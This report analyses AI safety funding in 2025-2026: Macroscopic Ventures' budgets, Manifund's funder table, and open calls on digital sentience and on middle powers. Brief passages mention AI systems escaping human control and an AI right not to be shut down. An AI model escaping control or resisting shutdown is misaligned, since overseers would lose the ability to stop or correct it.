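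The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) wrote in a job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), that AI agents were entering society much sooner than expected and that its activities, its research priorities and even what it means by Cooperative AI might have to change. The new chief executive would also have to find a wider range of donors. In *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, Fernández Ashman (2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute would take the post in October 2026.

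The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had already found some partners by then. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million each to work on the safety of large groups of AI agents that belong to different owners. ARIA is a British government research agency. These partners may have become interested only because such agents are now common, but CAIF had been working on the subject for five years and was available to run the fund with them.

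## What listings and open calls show for 2025 and 2026

Macroscopic Ventures allocated about $30 million in 2025 and planned to spend up to $100 million in 2026, which would make it one of the larger funders of AI safety. It's hard to tell where most of this money went because few of the newer grants seem to have been announced like those to CAIF and New York University. The evidence comes mainly from lists of funders, job advertisements and public calls for proposals.

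### Where the yearly totals come from

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists $30 million for Macroscopic in 2025 and an expected $100 million in 2026. Manifund, a platform where people fund projects in public, last updated this digest of funders on November 1, 2026. It warns that its numbers are often best guesses. For funders that support several causes, it aims to count only AI safety money.

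The $30 million probably includes more than AI safety grants. Manifund's only source for it is the EA Forum entry on the funder, where an editor gave it as the total for grants without citing a source or limiting it to AI. Macroscopic Ventures' job advertisement, *Operations Manager*, gives the same number as the amount allocated to "combined grantmaking and impact investing in 2025." Impact investing means buying shares in companies partly for the good they may do. If the Forum editor took the number from the advertisement, grants came to less than $30 million, and AI safety grants to even less. Macroscopic may also not have paid out all of the money that year.

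The $100 million figure is better sourced, but it is an upper limit. Manifund quotes Macroscopic's plan, from its grants page, to "give up to $100m in total" in its focus areas, which include animal welfare. In a hiring post and its Idealist profile, Macroscopic described what seems to be the same sum as "grants and investments" across all its fields. Manifund's column covers only AI safety donations, so the two $100 million figures probably measure different things.

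Suppose Macroscopic spends the full $100 million, including $30 million on shares and $15 million on animal welfare. That would leave $55 million for everything else, a little over half of Manifund's figure. This split is invented, and the real one doesn't seem to be public.

The funder's growth rate is also uncertain. Granted AI, a search site for grants, puts Macroscopic's 2024 grants at about $10 million but gives no source. The figure is plausible, since the $3 million payment to CAIF and the $1 million gift to New York University already make up 40% of it. Measured against that figure, the funder tripled its spending in 2025 and planned to more than triple it again. But if the 2024 figure leaves out investments and the later ones include them, its grants have grown more slowly.

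### How Macroscopic compares with other funders

These are Manifund's figures for the six funders that it expects to give the most in 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Unknown | $200 million | 18 |
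| Macroscopic | $30 million | Unknown | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | Unknown | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 88 | $64 million | 10 |

On these numbers, Macroscopic gave half as much as Longview in 2025 and about 7% as much as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It accounts for roughly 5% of the total across all of Manifund's rows in 2025, and would have about the same share in 2026 if it more than tripled its giving, because the total is expected to grow at a similar rate.

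Manifund got these figures in different ways. For Coefficient, it added up the grants in two public databases, which leave out some large grants. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, so its $60 million is money it directed, much of which belonged to other people.

Manifund also warns that some money may appear in more than one row, for example because of regrants, but it doesn't expect this to change the overall picture much. The effect on a single mid-sized funder could be larger. Macroscopic has joined calls for proposals run by Longview and Astralis, which have their own rows. If Macroscopic provided the whole $10 million for the Astralis call and both funders counted it, the same money would make up a tenth of each funder's expected total for 2026.

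The number of grants is also missing. Manifund says Macroscopic's grants range from $100,000 to $15 million, so $30 million could pay for between two and 300 of them.

### Searching for projects and inviting them

Macroscopic finds most of its grants through its own research. Anyone can email a proposal, but according to Manifund the funder doesn't respond to most of them. CLR's search for opportunities in 2021 depended mostly on personal contacts. Macroscopic's kind of search doesn't have to, because staff can survey a field and approach people they have never met. Still, a good applicant whom nobody at the funder has heard of may never be considered.

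An open call gives that applicant a better chance. People also learn from it what a funder wants, so they may start projects they wouldn't otherwise have considered. The main drawback is the time spent on unsuccessful proposals. CAIF funded about 1% of its applicants in 2024. A 2026 round by grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, made 33 grants from 581 applications, or about 6%. A private search wastes less of other people's time and may be the better choice when a funder already knows which few groups can do the work.

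Macroscopic took part in open calls in 2025 and 2026, each run by another organization, which probably saved it a lot of work. Its team page lists 17 people, including a grants director for AI governance and three grants associates, one of them for animal welfare.

### The 2025 call on AI welfare

The first of these calls was part of the Digital Sentience Consortium, which Longview Philanthropy announced in May 2025 with Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund. Digital sentience is the possible capacity of AI systems to have experiences. The consortium offered fellowships for researchers and for people changing careers, and invited proposals by July 9 for applied work.

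Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* described the small number of people in the field as the main bottleneck. The funders wanted to pay for new organizations, mentoring, workshops, and jobs at existing AI policy groups for people interested in sentience. They also wanted to fund research on which features accompany sentience, to what extent AI systems have them, and what would make a conscious system's experiences good or bad.

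One suggestion was to study what models report about themselves, which could avoid some philosophical disputes. But language models learn from text in which people often describe their feelings, so a model might produce the same descriptions without feeling anything. Such research would need a way to tell accurate reports from imitations.

The call also covered how governments might respond to AI systems with their own preferences. The funders mentioned citizens' assemblies, negotiation between people and AI, and economic or political rights. Rights for AI could conflict with safety, since a right not to be shut down would make a dangerous system harder to stop. The funders seem to have had such conflicts in mind, because their ideal applicant understood how digital sentience interacts with existential risk from AI. They also preferred people who approached the subject sensibly over advocates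 of a particular view.

The fellowships paid one to two years' salary plus research and travel costs, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. They were mainly for technical researchers such as computer scientists and neuroscientists, but exceptional legal scholars and social scientists could apply. The Navigation Fund has since handed its part of the work to the Astera Institute. The request for proposals gave no budget, so it can't be used to estimate Macroscopic's contribution.

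Longview Philanthropy (2026) opened a similar round the next year, with more specific technical questions and a deadline of July 24. It described the round as a call "at Longview Philanthropy", so Macroscopic may not have funded any of it.

### The 2026 call on middle powers

The call with the clearest budget is *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which Astralis Foundation ran with Macroscopic. Astralis expected to award around $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million, and closed applications on October 23, 2026. It is a British nonprofit that pools money from more than a dozen donors and normally doesn't accept unsolicited requests.

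Astralis uses "middle powers" to mean countries such as Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and blocs like the EU. It thinks the first AI systems that can automate AI research will almost certainly come from the United States or China, probably within a decade. Such systems could improve their successors faster and faster. They might help people make biological weapons, give a small group unchecked power, or escape human control.

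Astralis argues that countries other than the United States and China can still influence what happens. Some have important companies in the chip supply chain, and others could test AI models independently or check whether the two are keeping an agreement. It also points to what middle powers have already done. The EU passed the first binding rules for companies that develop the most advanced AI, Britain set up the first AI Safety Institute, and Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on research priorities.

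Astralis invited researchers, writers, builders and organizers of meetings to apply. It grouped the projects it wanted under five aims:

- helping middle powers recognize what is at stake
- building their leverage
- using that leverage to make AI safer
- helping the great powers coordinate
- getting more people to work on the subject

Leverage could also do harm. A country that controls a vital part of the supply chain might use it to demand access to the best models or to build up its own AI industry, and either could speed up the race. Astralis gives the safe use of leverage its own heading, but a grant that makes a country more powerful doesn't determine how its next government will use that power. The great powers might also ignore everyone else. The case for the call is strongest where a middle power has something both sides need, such as a neutral place to verify an agreement.

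Applicants with a project in mind could expect to spend under an hour on the first form. Astralis assessed applications as they came in and aimed to reply within four weeks and make a final decision within eight. On that schedule, people who applied on the last day should have a final answer by December 18, 2026.

Astralis runs the call, so it probably makes the final decisions, perhaps jointly with Macroscopic. Julian Hazell and Oscar Delaney drafted the text, and Astralis names six advisers, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who has worked at GovAI. The whole call has a budget of $10 million, and Macroscopic's share is unknown. Even if Macroscopic paid for everything, the call would use only a tenth of the most it planned to spend in 2026.

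### The search for individual grants

Manifund also runs Trace, a database of AI safety funding that it launched in August 2026. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database covered $2.8 billion and over 4,500 grants at launch. By November it covered $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. Trace includes rough estimates for money that funders don't report, and marks them as estimates.

These estimates can make up most of a funder's total. Trace lists $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which publishes no yearly figures, but individual grants account for only 9% of that. Trace may therefore show a large total for a funder but have very little information about who received the money.

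Manifund lists Macroscopic's own grants page among Trace's sources, so the page probably names at least some recipients. It's unlikely to be a complete list with amounts, because Manifund left Macroscopic's grant count blank in its bulletin and took the total from the EA Forum. For Coefficient, Manifund counted the grants and added them up itself.

Besides the recipients with known founding grants, the website Granted AI lists the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the AI welfare organization Eleos AI, the research group Rethink Priorities, and a second center at New York University that works on consciousness as Macroscopic grantees. In an appeal for its 2026 regranting program, Manifund mentions that ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, has received money from Macroscopic.

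| Recipient or call | Field | Date | Amount from Macroscopic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Sentience Consortium | AI welfare, field-building | Announced May 2025 | Unknown | Longview Philanthropy |
| Middle powers call | AI governance | Closed October 2026 | Unknown share of about $10 million | Astralis Foundation |
| ChinaTalk | China and technology | Unknown | Unknown | Manifund |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | AI governance | Unknown | Unknown | Granted AI |
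| Eleos AI | AI welfare | Unknown | Unknown | Granted AI |
| Rethink Priorities | Several causes | Unknown | Unknown | Granted AI |
| NYU center for mind, brain and consciousness | Consciousness | Unknown | Unknown | Granted AI |

The recipients listed by Granted AI still need to confirm their grants. Some of the undated grants may predate 2025, and a grant to Rethink Priorities could have been for animal welfare. Macroscopic Ventures has an interest in information security, but no recipient in that field seems to be public.

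### Wealth that depends on AI companies

AI safety funders have begun to discuss what would happen to their budgets if AI companies lost most of their value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asked how likely the leading companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He suspects that the donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, in addition to AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher.

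Another commenter suggested that the loss might matter less than it seems, because a crash would probably mean slower AI progress and so less urgent work for the money to support. Chen partly agreed, but pointed out that a company could also crash because a government shut it down in favor of a rival. The danger might then be as great as before, with much less money to deal with it.

Funders also worry about their independence. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that by default it would donate its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. It didn't want a financial interest in companies that its AI policy grants could affect. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

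Chen's examples don't include Macroscopic. Its exposure depends largely on how much of its early Anthropic stake it has kept, which doesn't seem to be public. Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market in autumn 2026, which should make it easier for early investors to sell.
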